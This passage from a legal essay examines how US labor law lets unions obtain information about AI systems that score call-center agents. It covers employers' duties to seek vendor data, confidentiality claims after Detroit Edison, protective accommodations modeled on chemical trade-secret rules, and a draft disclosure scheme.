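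*UPS* concerned a company's own records, but the duty to seek unavailable information probably also covers information held by outside companies. The Eleventh Circuit also relied on *Sara Lee Bakery Group* (2008), in which the Fifth Circuit stated the same duty. According to a Fifth Circuit opinion that appears to be from that case, a union wanted to know how many miles each driver doing subcontracted work had driven each day. A subcontractor would be the most likely source of those figures.

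This leaves open how hard an employer must press its vendor. A written request is surely the minimum. Beyond that, much probably depends on their contract. If the contract lets the insurer download logs or audit the system and the insurer never does either, it can hardly call its effort reasonable. If the contract gives no such right and the vendor refuses, the insurer has probably done enough once it sends the union the refusal, because the duty to bargain binds the employer and not the vendor. If the vendor agrees but charges a fee, the dispute becomes one about cost. The vendor contract is one of the most useful documents the union can get, because it shows what else the insurer could obtain.

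The union still has to show that the vendor's information is relevant. In IronTiger, the company willingly named the sister company's dispatcher, but later requests about that company failed because they concerned people outside the bargaining unit. A request for the vendor's error rates at another client's call center might fail for the same reason, unless the union could show that the system worked similarly at both call centers. A request for tests on the agents' own calls wouldn't have this problem.

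### What the union templates ask for

Some unions now have standard lists of questions about AI. CWA's *Sample Requests for Information on Workplace Artificial Intelligence Technologies* (updated May 2025) starts by asking for every AI tool, in use or under consideration, that affects the unit's working conditions. That request covers tools for customers if they change the amount or pace of employees' work, as the insurer's chatbot did.

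For a particular tool, CWA asks for its objectives and weightings, the management decisions it informs, and an example of the reports managers see. It also asks for the employer's request for bids, the winning bid, the final contract, the results of any pilot, and details of any testing for discrimination. It asks who can reuse the data, how long they keep it, and how the tool will affect costs and headcount. The template also recommends requesting a demonstration of the tool, including the screens supervisors use, and offers to bargain over confidentiality.

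The American Federation of Government Employees (AFGE), a union of federal employees, published a shorter template in 2024. AFGE's *Report of the Ad Hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence* asks for two years of records, including each program's version number, the date the agency began using it, the vendor's guidance, and the contract, especially any contract with a liability waiver. It also says that if the agency knows material exists but doesn't have it, the agency should identify the material and say who has it.

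Federal agencies work under a different statute from private employers. U.S. Coast Guard guidance describes the duty as covering data that an agency normally maintains and that is reasonably available and necessary for negotiation. An agency therefore has a better excuse than a private employer when only the vendor has the logs. AFGE's template includes an explanation of the union's "particularized need" for the information. A private-sector union does not have to explain its need for presumptively relevant information, but after IronTiger a few lines of explanation would be wise.

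Sorted by where the insurer would probably find the answers, the two templates look like this:

| Where the answer is | Examples | What the insurer should do |
|---|---|---|
| The insurer's own files | Names of tools, start dates, the contract, the winning bid, training materials, sample reports, discipline policies | Supply the relevant parts |
| The vendor | Past version numbers, weightings built into the product, discrimination tests, storage and reuse of data | Ask the vendor, and document any refusal |
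| Nowhere yet | Forecasts of savings or job losses that nobody has made, task-by-task effects on each job title that nobody has studied | Tell the union, and supply any underlying records |

Where an item belongs can depend on what the insurer has done. If a manager used a headcount forecast to get the purchase approved, the forecast is in the insurer's files. If nobody made one, the duty to supply information probably does not require the insurer to write one for the union. In the UPS request, by contrast, the phone numbers already existed and someone only had to collect them. A complete list of AI tools is closer to the UPS case, since the insurer knows or can find out what software it uses, even if the information is scattered across departments.

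Neither template includes a request for the logs behind individual decisions, and CWA's also omits version numbers. A union disputing a particular score should add both. It should also cut requests it can't justify, such as CWA's request for projected tax savings, which wouldn't help an agent contest a suspension.

### A rented model with no logs

Suppose the insurer rents a general-purpose language model directly from its developer instead of buying a scoring service. A manager writes the prompt, a short program sends each transcript to the model, and only the final score goes into the agent's file. The insurer keeps no logs. In June it suspends an agent, partly because of a score of 62 on a call in March, and it can't say which version of the model produced that score.

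The union can still get a lot of information. The insurer has the prompt and the program, and probably the recording and transcript. The model version may also be easier to find than the insurer thinks. Developers often offer both dated versions of a model and a general name that points to the newest one. If the insurer's program uses a dated version, the program and its change history should show which one. If it uses the general name, the developer's release dates should narrow down the possibilities. After the UPS ruling, an insurer that says "we don't know" without checking its own program has not made a reasonable effort.

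The insurer must also ask the developer whether it still has the inputs and outputs from March. A developer may delete such records within weeks, so they may be gone if the union first asks in June. UPS's daily time cards expired after two and a half weeks, and UPS kept some other records for no more than 30 days.

If the search finds no log and no test of the prompt, the insurer can say so, document what it did, and probably satisfy the law. This is a serious weakness in the labor-law approach, because an employer that records less has less to disclose. The Board suggested that it mattered whether Qwest had answered the union, but not that Qwest should have recorded outages on individual phones. Running the March transcript through the model again would not replace the missing log, because a newer version, or even the same one, might answer differently.

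Missing records can hurt the insurer too. If the insurer defends the scores as accurate, the union can ask for proof under *Truitt*, and admitting that the system was never tested would be damaging. An arbitrator might also hesitate to uphold a suspension based on a score nobody can check.

For future disputes, the union could bargain for a clause that makes the insurer store the model version, the prompt and every verdict for a year. But it should word the clause carefully, because the employer could argue that the clause limits what information it owes. UPS's contract required it to give the union a monthly list of new hires with their names and addresses, and UPS argued that this clause settled what contact information it owed. The Eleventh Circuit did not decide whether UPS was right, but it sent that part of the case back because the Board had not examined the contract first.

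That argument relies on a 2019 Board rule that gave effect to a contract's plain terms. The Board overturned that rule in *Endurance*, but the D.C. Circuit still starts with the contract's ordinary meaning, and an employer that loses before the Board can take its case there. The union could largely avoid the problem by adding a sentence to the clause saying that the clause adds to the union's rights to information under federal law and does not replace them.

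## Confidentiality: what may be withheld and who must prove it

An employer may accept that information is relevant and still refuse to hand it over because it is secret. The leading case on such refusals concerned a paper-based scoring system. Detroit Edison, an electric utility, used aptitude tests to decide whom to promote, and its workers' union wanted to see the questions.

### The Detroit Edison tests

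Detroit Edison posted six openings for "Instrument Man B," a job working on precision instruments at its Monroe power plant. Ten employees at the plant applied, and all scored below the company's test cutoff of 10.3. The company then promoted people from its other units who had passed but had less seniority. According to the Sixth Circuit's *National Labor Relations Board v. the Detroit Edison Company* (1977), the union's contract based promotions on seniority unless the candidates' qualifications and abilities differed significantly. The union filed a grievance and asked for the tests, the answer sheets and the scores.

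The tests were supposed to predict how well someone would learn the job. At oral argument in *Detroit Edison Company v. National Labor Relations Board* (1978), the company's lawyer, John McGuinn, told the U.S. Supreme Court that people who scored above the cutoff had an 80% chance of succeeding in the job and those below it had an 80% chance of failing. The union accepted that the company could use standardized tests, but said it needed to see the test papers to check whether the company had used them fairly.

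The company gave the union a good deal, but not the papers themselves:

| What the company did | Material |
|---|---|
| Gave to the union | Two validation studies (research on whether the scores predicted success in the job), 146 sample questions similar to the real ones, an explanation of how it weighted the tests, and all the applicants' scores with letters in place of names |
| Offered on a condition | The named score of anyone who consented, and the tests themselves if they went to a qualified psychologist chosen by the union |
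| Refused | The tests and answer sheets if they went directly to the union, and named scores without consent |

The company also offered to let the union's representative take the tests. The union turned down the psychologist and did not ask anyone for consent.

An administrative law judge ordered the company to give the tests and answer sheets to a psychologist of the union's choice, who could advise the union fully, and to give the union the scores with the test takers' names. The company accepted the psychologist but objected to releasing the scores. The Board then ordered the company to give everything directly to the union. The union could use the tests only for the grievance, could not copy them or reveal them to people likely to take them, and had to return them afterwards. The Sixth Circuit enforced that order by two votes to one. It thought the union might need a psychologist's advice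 but should decide that for itself.

The grievance had meanwhile gone to arbitration without the tests. The arbitrator told the company to reconsider three applicants who had scored between 9.3 and 10.3, and the company gave one of them the job.

### Two holdings and a dissent

In *Detroit Edison Co. v. NLRB* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for the company on both the tests and the scores. It held, five to four, that the National Labor Relations Board had abused its discretion by ordering the company to give the tests and answer sheets directly to the union. It also held, six to three, that the company had met its duty to bargain by offering to release named scores with the employees' consent. Justice John Paul Stevens, who joined the majority on the scores, dissented on the tests.

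The first holding concerned only the Board's remedy. The company had not properly disputed the relevance of the tests before the Board, and the majority did not explicitly overturn the finding that withholding them was unlawful. When the case returned to the Sixth Circuit, that court declined to enforce the order to deliver the tests directly to the union or to release the scores unconditionally (*National Labor Relations Board v. Detroit Edison Company*, 1979). Neither court ruled out delivery to a psychologist. An insurer that cites *Detroit Edison* to keep its scoring system entirely secret is therefore claiming a broader right than the company won.

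On the tests, the majority reasoned that a union's need for information does not entitle it to whatever form it asks for. The company had proved its interest in secrecy. Its contract let it use aptitude tests, there was evidence that the tests were valid, and they would stop being valid if applicants could learn the questions in advance.

The Board's restrictions did too little to protect that interest. The union had not been a party in the court of appeals, so a court might be unable to punish it for contempt (disobeying a court order). And no sanction would apply to an accidental leak, which was the most likely problem. McGuinn had described how someone might leave the papers on a desk or in an unsecured drawer, where somebody else could pick them up. The company would then need years to validate a replacement.

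On the named scores, the majority relied on how sensitive test results are and how easily the union could have asked for consent. It also saw no evidence that the company had invented its concern about confidentiality to obstruct the union.

Justice Byron White, dissenting in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Detroit Edison Co. v. National Labor Relations Board*, thought the union could be trusted to keep the tests confidential. He said it had represented Detroit Edison's workers since about 1943 and had no reason to endanger that relationship or to anger members who had passed the tests honestly. He also objected that hiring a psychologist would cost money, which might discourage the union from asking for the tests, and would put an outsider at the center of a dispute that Congress had left to employers and unions.

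White also objected that the majority had presumed what the company should have had to prove. The company's evidence that low scorers would face harassment was one psychologist's recollection of events "many, many years ago." The union could have used the named papers to look for marking mistakes, since the company's staff had marked them by hand, and to look for bias by comparing scores with what it knew about the employees. If some employees withheld consent, the union might miss a pattern.

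White seems right about the effect of requiring consent. The employees with the lowest scores may be the least willing to release them, and those scores are the most likely to show a bias.

### Which reasons apply to a scoring model

A leaked aptitude test loses its value because the next applicants will face the same questions. Most of what the call center union wants carries less of this risk. A customer's call from March won't come in again, so its transcript and verdicts would do little to help an agent cheat. The prompt is more like a test paper, since the model applies the same instructions to every call and knowing them could help agents game the scores. *Detroit Edison* gives the insurer almost no support for withholding the weightings, because the company in that case explained its own weightings to the union.

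The majority's reasoning also depended on its view that the company had shown its tests worked. At oral argument, a justice asked whether the union would have a greater right to see a test that predicted nothing. McGuinn said yes, and that a very suspect test should go to a psychologist of the union's choice, though not to everyone. He also conceded that the National Labor Relations Act required the company to hand over its validation studies. These concessions don't bind other employers, but they are consistent with the majority's reasoning.

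An insurer with no validation study can't make the same argument, because nobody has shown that its system is valid. An accuracy figure from the vendor might not be enough. Detroit Edison claimed that its scores predicted success in the job, whereas accuracy figures like Dialpad's measure only agreement with existing labels. To make a comparable claim, the insurer would need evidence that agents with higher scores serve customers better. The union should ask for this evidence first, because without it the insurer loses one of its main reasons for secrecy.

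That would not defeat every claim to secrecy, because a vendor's code can be a trade secret even if it produces poor scores.

Even a valid system can be wrong about one person. Norton Come, the Board's lawyer, pointed out that the sample questions tested words such as "homage" and "droll." If an applicant had done well on the science questions but failed because of his vocabulary, the union could argue that he was able to do the job. One justice found this inconsistent, since the union had accepted that the tests were valid. But by the company's own figures, about two in ten people below the cutoff would have succeeded, so the union could accept the tests as valid and still ask whether a particular applicant was one of them.

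One of the company's own experts had told the arbitrator something similar, in testimony that White's dissent quotes. The expert said examiners always looked at the separate parts of a test, because someone whose native language wasn't English might do unusually badly on the verbal parts, and the examiners might then decide not to score the test at all. An agent who thinks the software misheard her accent is asking for much the same check. She needs the transcripts and verdicts from her own calls, and the insurer would struggle to justify keeping those secret from her.

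Accidental leaks are at least as likely with software as with paper, because files are easy to copy. The damage would depend on what leaked. A vendor could probably rewrite and retest a leaked prompt much faster than Detroit Edison could validate a new test, but it couldn't undo what a competitor had learned from leaked source code.

The risk also depends on whom a court could punish. *Detroit Edison Co. v. Nat'l Labor Relations Bd*, on the legal website Go Syfert, lists later cases including *Randy's Trucking* (2023), in which a California appeals court considered White's dissent. The court noted that a judge could punish the plaintiffs' attorney for violating a protective order, which limits who may see disclosed evidence and how they may use it. A union that receives a prompt outside a lawsuit would face no such order. It could sign a confidentiality agreement, but McGuinn argued that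 if the union broke it, the employer could only bring an ordinary contract suit.

The ruling on named scores may be the insurer's best argument if the union asks for every agent's results. But Detroit Edison's psychologists had promised the test takers confidentiality, and the company said that even its own managers did not see named scores. The insurer's managers see them and suspend people because of them. The insurer could still reasonably replace names with codes, as Detroit Edison did with letters. To look for bias, the union would also need to know which codes belonged to agents with a particular accent.

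### What the employer must prove

Since *Detroit Edison*, the Board has put the burden of proof on the employer, as White wanted. An employer that withholds relevant information as confidential must promptly raise a legitimate and substantial interest in secrecy and prove that it has one. The Board weighs that interest against the union's need only if the employer has done both. Even an employer with a good case must usually offer the union another way to meet that need.

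*Metropolitan Edison Co* (1999) shows how the NLRB weighs a union's need for information against an employer's interest in confidentiality. An informant told the operator of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant that Ned Eppinger, the chairman of the union's safety committee, was stealing food from the cafeteria. The company put him under surveillance, confirmed the tip and fired him. The union suspected that the company had singled him out for his union work, and asked for the names of the informant and the person who had made the original allegation. The company refused, saying that both could face retaliation.

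The Board assumed that the company had a legitimate and substantial interest in protecting informants, but gave it limited weight. In earlier cases it had given "unusually great weight" to protecting people who reported drug use, partly because drugs could affect how employees did their jobs. But stealing cafeteria food threatened nobody's safety. The risk of retaliation was speculative because there was no evidence of past violence, and the union had a specific reason to suspect discrimination. The Board held that the company had broken the law by refusing outright instead of discussing an alternative, but did not order it to reveal the names. Member Brame dissented, noting that the company had promised the informants confidentiality and had fired Eppinger on evidence it gathered itself.

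An insurer is in a similar position to Metropolitan Edison if it says only that agents who saw the prompt would game the system. The fear is reasonable but speculative. The insurer's argument would be stronger if it could show that agents had done this at other call centers. Likewise, a vendor that claims a trade secret should be able to identify the secret parts of a document and explain what a competitor would gain from them.

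The Board and the courts have recognized several kinds of confidential information:

| Kind | Examples from labor cases | Possible claim at the call center |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive personal information | Named aptitude scores, a company doctor's records | Co-workers' scores, customers' account details |
| Material that secrecy keeps useful | Aptitude test questions | The prompt |
| Identities of people at risk | Informants, employees who had faced harassment during a strike | A co-worker who reported an agent |
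| Trade secrets | The ingredients of industrial chemicals | Source code, the vendor's testing methods |
| Legally privileged documents | A lawyer's advice to the employer | A legal memo about the scoring system |

A confidentiality claim of one of these kinds does not always justify withholding information. White cited a Board decision that a company doctor's records were confidential unless the union needed them for a particular grievance. White also listed court decisions rejecting confidentiality claims over wage data, job evaluations and the prices a company charged. Job evaluations are probably the closest of these to the insurer's weightings, since both concern how an employer judges work.

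An employer can also hurt its case by raising confidentiality too late. In the NLRB's *Pacific Bell Telephone Company d/b/a AT&T California* (2025), the union CWA had asked for records about an employee's discipline, including the company's last five similar investigations. The company took six months to finish answering, and the Board found the delay unlawful. Pacific Bell had cited a 2020 decision in favor of TDY Industries, which had also been slow to supply some information. But TDY had raised confidentiality immediately, asked to discuss the union's need, and promptly supplied everything else, while Pacific Bell had done none of these things.

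Pacific Bell eventually supplied the records, so the decision doesn't establish that an employer who raises a confidentiality claim late loses it permanently. There was also some doubt about the Board's membership, because the president had removed one of its three members in January 2025 and a court had declared the removal void three weeks before the decision. All three members agreed about the delay, however. The decision gives the insurer a reason to name the documents it considers secret soon after the request arrives, and to send the rest.

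In July 2026, Harvard lost a case over its refusal to give its police officers' union a written report. According to the NLRB's summary (2026), the report was plainly relevant because it concerned one of the union's members, and Harvard, which had to prove that the report was confidential, had not done so. The law firm FMG, in *NLRB Decision Involving Harvard Highlights Tension Between Union Rights and Workplace Investigation*, advises employers to keep a clear record of why they withheld or altered information.

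The same rule would help an agent who disputes her scores. If the vendor reviewed her calls and marked its report "confidential," the insurer would still have to show why the report was confidential. The insurer might succeed for a paragraph about how the software works, but probably not for the vendor's conclusion that three of the verdicts on her calls were wrong.

### Privilege, bargaining notes and legal reviews

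This weighing does not apply to documents in an exempt category. The strength of the union's need no longer matters, and the parties instead dispute whether a document belongs in the category. In *Metropolitan Edison*, the Board refused to create such a category for informants' names.

The Labor Board has been more willing to protect notes from contract negotiations. In June 2026 a divided Board kept a standard that generally exempts them from disclosure, according to Bloomberg Law's *Labor Board Retains Disclosure Exemption for Bargaining Notes* (2026). The standard came from a 2021 ruling for Stericycle, which had refused to give its notes to a Teamsters affiliate. The dissent argued that the exemption creates practical problems, according to Bloomberg Law's *Case* (2026).

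James Murphy and Scott Mayer, both appointed by the second Trump administration, formed the Stericycle majority. They also took part in the Harvard decision, and its official summary records no dissent. Supporting an exemption for notes evidently didn't make them lenient about unproven confidentiality claims.

The exemption for notes should do limited harm to the agents' union. If the insurer's negotiator writes down the vendor's error rate during a bargaining session, the union probably can't get the notes, but it can still ask for the vendor's email the figure came from.

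An exemption for legal advice could matter more. Law360's *NLRB Privilege Ruling Could Shift Fights Over Info Requests* reported in September 2026 that the National Labor Relations Board had recently found that employers may withhold documents covered by attorney-client privilege when a union requests information. Experts told Law360 that the decision could lead to more litigation over privilege claims and affect how employers approach grievance arbitration.

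Suppose an insurer hires a law firm to find out whether its scoring system discriminates. The firm has a statistician compare the scores given to agents with different accents, then writes the insurer a memo about its legal risk. The agents' union probably can't get the memo. But legal privilege protects communications made to obtain legal advice, not the underlying facts, and the insurer can't make existing call records privileged by sending them to a lawyer. The union could ask for the same scores and transcripts and make its own comparison.

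The statistician's results are harder to classify. The insurer has a good argument for privilege if the lawyers needed the results to advise it, but a weaker one if it would have run the same test anyway to decide whether to keep the software. Employers may respond by having lawyers commission all their bias tests, which would make an unfavorable result especially hard for a union to discover.

If the insurer tells the union that the system passed a bias test, the union can ask for proof under *Truitt*, and courts often find that a party gives up the privilege by relying on the advice it wants to withhold. The insurer would therefore have to choose between keeping the results secret and using them to defend the system.

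The vendor may have commissioned a legal review of its own. If it showed the report to the insurer while selling the software, it may have lost privilege over it, because voluntary disclosure to outsiders usually ends the privilege. The union would therefore do better to ask for all tests of the system, the data behind them, and the names of everyone who received the results, rather than for "the legal review."

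## Accommodation: disclosure on protective terms

An employer that proves a good reason for secrecy must still propose an alternative, called an accommodation, that protects the secret and meets the union's need. Giving the employer this duty is sensible because the union hasn't seen the documents.

### Who has to propose the terms

The NLRB's *Borgess Medical Center* (2004) applied this rule to a hospital in Kalamazoo, Michigan. The hospital had fired a nurse, Harry Wagner, for giving a patient the wrong medication, which temporarily paralyzed the patient, and then trying to hide the mistake. Among other things, Wagner had not filed an incident report, the form staff fill in when something goes wrong with a patient's treatment. His union asked for incident reports to learn how the hospital had treated other employees who made medication errors. The hospital refused, citing a Michigan law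 that keeps hospitals' reviews of their own care confidential.

The Board accepted that the hospital had a legitimate interest in confidentiality but found that the hospital had still broken the law. On the day of the request, the hospital's lawyer had offered testimony from the emergency department's director that the hospital had not disciplined other employees who made medication errors. The union would not have learned from this whether those employees had reported their own mistakes, which mattered because the hospital accused Wagner of a cover-up. In a later letter, the hospital said only that it was willing to discuss the matter. The Board held that the employer must formulate a reasonable accommodation and that the union need not propose a precise alternative.

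The hospital could easily have made a better offer, since in earlier disputes it had given the union summaries of incident reports, including the names of the employees who filed them. The union won but gained little, because an arbitrator had already ruled for the hospital on Wagner's firing and the Board's majority decided that the union no longer needed the reports.

The same hospital and union returned to the Board in 2023 in the case about the Crisis Prevention Institute techniques. The hospital again cited Michigan law, this time to withhold notes of a director's interpretation of the techniques a nurse had used. According to the NLRB's summary (2023), the Board found that the union's need for the information clearly outweighed the hospital's interest in confidentiality. The Board added that the hospital would have broken the law even if its confidentiality interest had outweighed the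 union's need, because it had offered no accommodation. The hospital could black out legal theories and opinions elsewhere in the notes, but not the interpretation itself.

A union still takes a risk if it leaves all the work to the employer. In *Oncor*, the Dallas utility offered its union access to thousands of work orders, which contained customers' information. The two sides discussed a confidentiality agreement that would have saved the cost of removing that information. Oncor asked the union to propose one, but the union neither did so nor asked Oncor to write one, and waited for a ruling instead. The Board found that Oncor had done enough, and the Fifth Circuit agreed. If the insurer makes a serious offer and asks for the union's draft, the union should send one or tell the insurer to write it.

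### The chemical cases

The Board's treatment of trade secrets owes a lot to three disputes about chemicals in factories. In 1977 the Oil, Chemical and Atomic Workers International Union began a national program to help its local branches investigate hazards at work. One branch wrote to 3M (then Minnesota Mining and Manufacturing) about its Chemolite plant in Cottage Grove, Minnesota. Another sent much the same letter to Colgate-Palmolive about its plant in Kansas City, Kansas. They asked for:

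- the generic names of all substances that the plant used or produced
- illness and death statistics for past and present employees
- the results of medical studies of employees and of studies of toxic agents
- health information from insurance and workers' compensation claims
- a list of the contaminants the company monitored, and data on exposure to radiation and heat.

Both branches said they would accept any convenient format. A different union, the International Chemical Workers, had asked Borden Chemical in 1976 for a list of the materials its members handled at a plant in Fremont, California.

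3M answered that it kept no illness or death statistics, that a list of names wouldn't help the union and might reveal trade secrets, and that medical records could go only to an employee's own doctor. It told the union to rely on the company to keep employees safe. Colgate's plant manager called the request "more of a fishing expedition than a specific question." Borden supplied most of what its union had asked for in 1976, but in November 1977 it finally refused to provide the list because it contained trade secrets.

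In April 1982 the Board ruled against all three companies, and a federal appeals court, the D.C. Circuit, enforced its orders in full in *Oil, Chemical & Atomic Workers Local Union No. 6-418 v. NLRB* (1983). The companies had to supply most of the information immediately. 3M and Colgate could withhold only the names of trade-secret materials and medical details that could identify an employee. Borden had to name every material that wasn't a trade secret. Because the secret names were a tiny part of what the unions wanted, the companies could not use them to justify refusing the whole request.

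The Board ordered the companies to bargain over the conditions on which the unions might see the secret names, but did not order them to reveal the names. It accepted that the companies could refuse to disclose the names unconditionally, but they had prevented any discussion of conditions by insisting that the information was irrelevant. It thought that companies and unions with long and fairly good relationships could design safeguards better than it could.

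The unions wanted the Board to declare them entitled to the names before leaving the terms of disclosure to bargaining. Judge Harry Edwards rejected this. After *Detroit Edison*, he reasoned, a union's right to confidential information depends on whether there are adequate safeguards for it. The Board would probably find a violation if a company refused disclosure even though workable terms existed, but it might have to let the company keep its secret if there were no such terms. The court declined to say how the Board should balance the competing interests in that case.

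The unions had reason to be dissatisfied. More than five years after their requests, they had won only the right to negotiate over the secret names, and the companies might never have to disclose them. In a law review note on the decision, Gevertz argued that the court's approach could unduly limit access to information and the scope of bargaining. However, because the companies had refused to discuss terms, the Board had little evidence about which safeguards would work.

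### The rule on secret ingredients

In November 1983 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which writes US workplace safety rules, addressed the same conflict by regulation. Its Hazard Communication Standard required chemical makers to label containers and supply data sheets describing each chemical's hazards. A maker could keep an ingredient's name secret from workers, but had to reveal it to health professionals who served those workers if they showed a need for it and could keep it confidential.

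OSHA had assumed that using the name of a trade-secret chemical took professional expertise. The United Steelworkers objected that many workers had no access to a health professional, and in 1985 the Third Circuit agreed. OSHA then amended the rule to let employees and their representatives get the name on the same conditions as professionals (OSHA, 1985). The court also made OSHA exclude from its definition of a trade secret any ingredient that a competitor could readily identify by analyzing the product.

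ILPI's *The OSHA Hazard Communication Standard (HCS)* contains the rule's present text, which took effect in July 2024. A maker that keeps an ingredient's name secret must still describe the ingredient's properties and effects on the data sheet, and must state there that it is withholding the name. The maker may also keep the exact concentration secret if it gives a range from a fixed list. For example, it would list a substance that makes up 22% of a mixture as 10% to 30%.

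Outside an emergency, a worker, union or health professional who wants the name must:

1. ask in writing
2. describe at least one of seven health needs, such as assessing a hazard, choosing protective equipment or studying the effects of exposure
3. explain why the name is essential, and why information about the chemical's effects and how to control, monitor and treat exposure would not be enough
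4. describe how they will keep the name confidential
5. sign an agreement to use it only for the stated need, and to release it to nobody except OSHA unless the agreement or the company allows it.

The agreement may fix damages in advance if the sum is a reasonable estimate of the likely harm. In a medical emergency, the company must tell the treating professional immediately and can ask for the paperwork later.

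A company that refuses to disclose the name must do so in writing within 30 days, with evidence that the name is a trade secret and an explanation of how other information could meet the need. The requester can then go to OSHA. The company faces a citation if the name isn't really a trade secret, or if the requester has a legitimate need, has signed the agreement and can protect the name. If the company shows that an agreement would not protect the name well enough, OSHA can add conditions.

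This is harder on the requester than labor law's presumption of relevance, but the rule settles what the chemical cases left open. It sets a deadline, outlines an agreement, and, if the two sides can't agree, entitles a worker with a real need and adequate safeguards to the chemical's name.

The rule would need some changes to work for AI. It never requires a company to reveal a secret manufacturing process, and a vendor would probably say that its source code and training methods count as one. The prompt is more like an ingredient, since it goes into every score. But a worker who learns a chemical's name can look up decades of research on it. An agent who reads a prompt still won't know how often the system is wrong, so a similar rule for scoring systems would have to require test results as well as the prompt.

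### Comparing the protective terms

Employers and unions can choose among several kinds of protection, and often combine them.

| Arrangement | What it protects | What it hides | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redaction | Customers' details, co-workers' names, secret passages | Whatever the employer blacks out | The employer removes too much, or the rest makes little sense |
| Summary | The original documents | The facts of particular cases | The author leaves out what the union needs |
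| Aggregate figures | Individuals and the system's design | Single decisions and small groups | A good average conceals a high error rate for one group |
| Confidentiality agreement | The secret, from outsiders | Nothing from the people who sign, but a lot from other members | Someone leaks it, or fear of a lawsuit stops the union from using it |
| Expert-only review | Code, prompts and test materials | The material itself, from the people who know the work | The union can't afford an expert, or the expert misses something an agent would notice |
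| Supervised inspection | Documents that are easy to copy | Anything a reader can't find or write down in the time allowed | Reading a program may not show how it behaves |
| Phased disclosure | The most sensitive material, until the union shows a need for it | Problems that only the later material would reveal | The employer stalls until the grievance is over |

Redaction works best when the sensitive part is easy to separate from the rest, as it was in the hospital's notes. Removing names may not be enough to protect people, since a shift pattern could identify someone in a team of six agents. The D.C. Circuit approved the medical disclosures partly because 3M and Colgate could delete anything that might reasonably identify an employee.

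Summaries and descriptions are safe for the vendor but can be nearly useless to the union. A statement that a system "takes fairness into account" doesn't show whether it succeeds. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, accept that general descriptions can't reveal bias and that auditors need more detail. They are more hopeful about redacted code, and suggest that a company could show how a hiring program processes a résumé while hiding the weightings. That might help an auditor, but it would be of little use to a suspended agent, because she needs the weightings.

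### When to doubt a claim of secrecy

Cofone and Strandburg, both law professors, also offer a way to decide how much secrecy a system deserves. They argue that organizations that make decisions about people are, to varying degrees, agents of the public. A principal-agent problem arises when such an organization's interests differ from the public's and it can hide what it does. A vendor that skimped on testing has as much reason to claim trade secrecy as one with a valuable invention, and an outsider can't easily tell which is which.

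They would therefore start with a system's error profile: how often it wrongly favors people, how often it wrongly rejects them, and how those rates differ between groups. They see no legitimate risk of gaming or of losing trade secrets in publishing these figures, which would help to show what else the company should disclose:

- If the system is very inaccurate, the company should disclose nearly everything, because there is little worth protecting.
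- If it is accurate for every group, people will seldom be able to game it, since the surest way to get a good score is to deserve one. A developer may still need some protection from competitors.
- If it is moderately accurate, secrecy may be justified. But when errors fall more heavily on one group, or mostly in one direction, the company should have to justify the pattern or disclose more.

Under this test, Cofone and Strandburg would count the lack of an error profile against a company. They suggest that policymakers might ban the system until someone produces an error profile. This would remove much of the advantage employers gain under labor law by keeping few records.

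The proposal is theoretical, and an employer could object that it acts for its owners rather than for the public. Cofone and Strandburg apply the idea to only some private decisions. The objection matters less where employees have a union, because the duty to bargain already makes the employer answerable to the union. I worry more about the error profile.

The vendor usually calculates a system's accuracy, and can inflate the figure by choosing convenient "correct" answers to compare the system's output with. Cofone and Strandburg would make companies publish their methods as well, which helps only if somebody checks them.

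A call scorer that is right 87% of the time probably belongs in the middle group. If its errors were twice as common for agents with one accent, the insurer would have to explain why or disclose more to the union. This gives phased disclosure a trigger that doesn't depend on the insurer's goodwill.

### A draft for the call center

Take the agent whom the insurer suspended for an average score below 70, and suppose it considers the prompt and the vendor's tests confidential. It could offer the union these terms:

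1. **Within five working days, with no limit on use:** the questions, the weightings, the cutoff, the model version, and the system's error profile with an explanation of how the vendor calculated it. The agent and her union also get the transcripts, verdicts and confidence figures for her own calls, without customers' details.
2. **Within fifteen working days, under a confidentiality agreement:** other agents' scores for the same period and any discipline that followed, with codes in place of names.
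3. **In the same period, by supervised inspection:** the full prompt, which two union representatives and an adviser may read at the insurer's office. They may take notes and come back.
4. **If the error profile shows an unexplained gap between groups, or the prompt uses something other than the call:** an expert chosen by the union examines the vendor's tests and, if necessary, its code. The insurer pays. The expert gives the union conclusions and reasons, but not the code.
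5. **Throughout:** grievance deadlines stop running until the insurer has supplied what it owes. An arbitrator can read the originals and settle disputes about redactions.

The second item would let the union compare one employee's punishment with how the employer treated others, as Wagner's union wanted to do. The fifth would keep the grievance open until the information arrives.

The fourth item is the most generous, and the Board might not require it. It addresses Justice White's complaint in *Detroit Edison* that a union would have to pay for its own psychologist. It also depends on the vendor's cooperation, so the insurer should secure the right to an expert review when it buys the system. A small employer might reasonably offer to split the cost.

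### What the union can tell its members

A confidentiality agreement can make it hard for union officers to justify their decisions to the members who elect them and may vote on contracts. If an officer reads the prompt and decides to drop a grievance, she may be unable to explain why, and members may suspect that she has made a deal with management.

The chemical rule suggests a partial solution. Workers can learn from the data sheet that a solvent damages the liver, even if only the union's safety officer knows its name. A confidentiality agreement about a scoring system could likewise protect the wording of the prompt but leave the union free to share its conclusions. The officer could then tell members that the system makes twice as many mistakes about agents with a particular accent, and that the union wants the insurer to stop using it for discipline.

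Protective terms don't work when the complaint is about the confidential material itself. If the prompt includes an instruction to mark agents down for saying "no problem," the union can't explain its complaint without revealing that instruction. In that case, the insurer is punishing agents for breaking a rule they have never seen, so it should disclose the instruction.

The union should also read the clause on permitted uses carefully. The chemical rule allows a disclosed secret to be used only for the health need stated in the request. If the agents' union accepted similar wording when it requested information for one grievance, it might be unable to use what it learned to bargain for a better system. It should ask for permission to use the information in grievances and bargaining, and to give it to arbitrators and government agencies.

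Fixed damages are another danger, since a large enough sum could frighten a small local into saying nothing. The agreement could let the union show the insurer a draft of what it plans to tell members. The union could then send the draft unless the insurer objected within two working days, in which case an arbitrator would decide.

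## Testing: what each kind of access can establish

Even when an employer hands over all its figures, the union may be unable to tell whether they are right. The union may then want to run its own test, and the Board has upheld the right to do so in disputes over piecework and noise.

### Time studies and noise readings

The Fafnir Bearing Company made ball bearings in New Britain, Connecticut, and paid its workers by the piece. An engineer timed people doing a job and worked out how many units an average employee could make in an hour. This took a good deal of judgment, because the engineer adjusted the time if he thought a worker was unusually slow or fast, and then he added an allowance for fatigue and delay. The company set more than 10,000 new piece rates a year.

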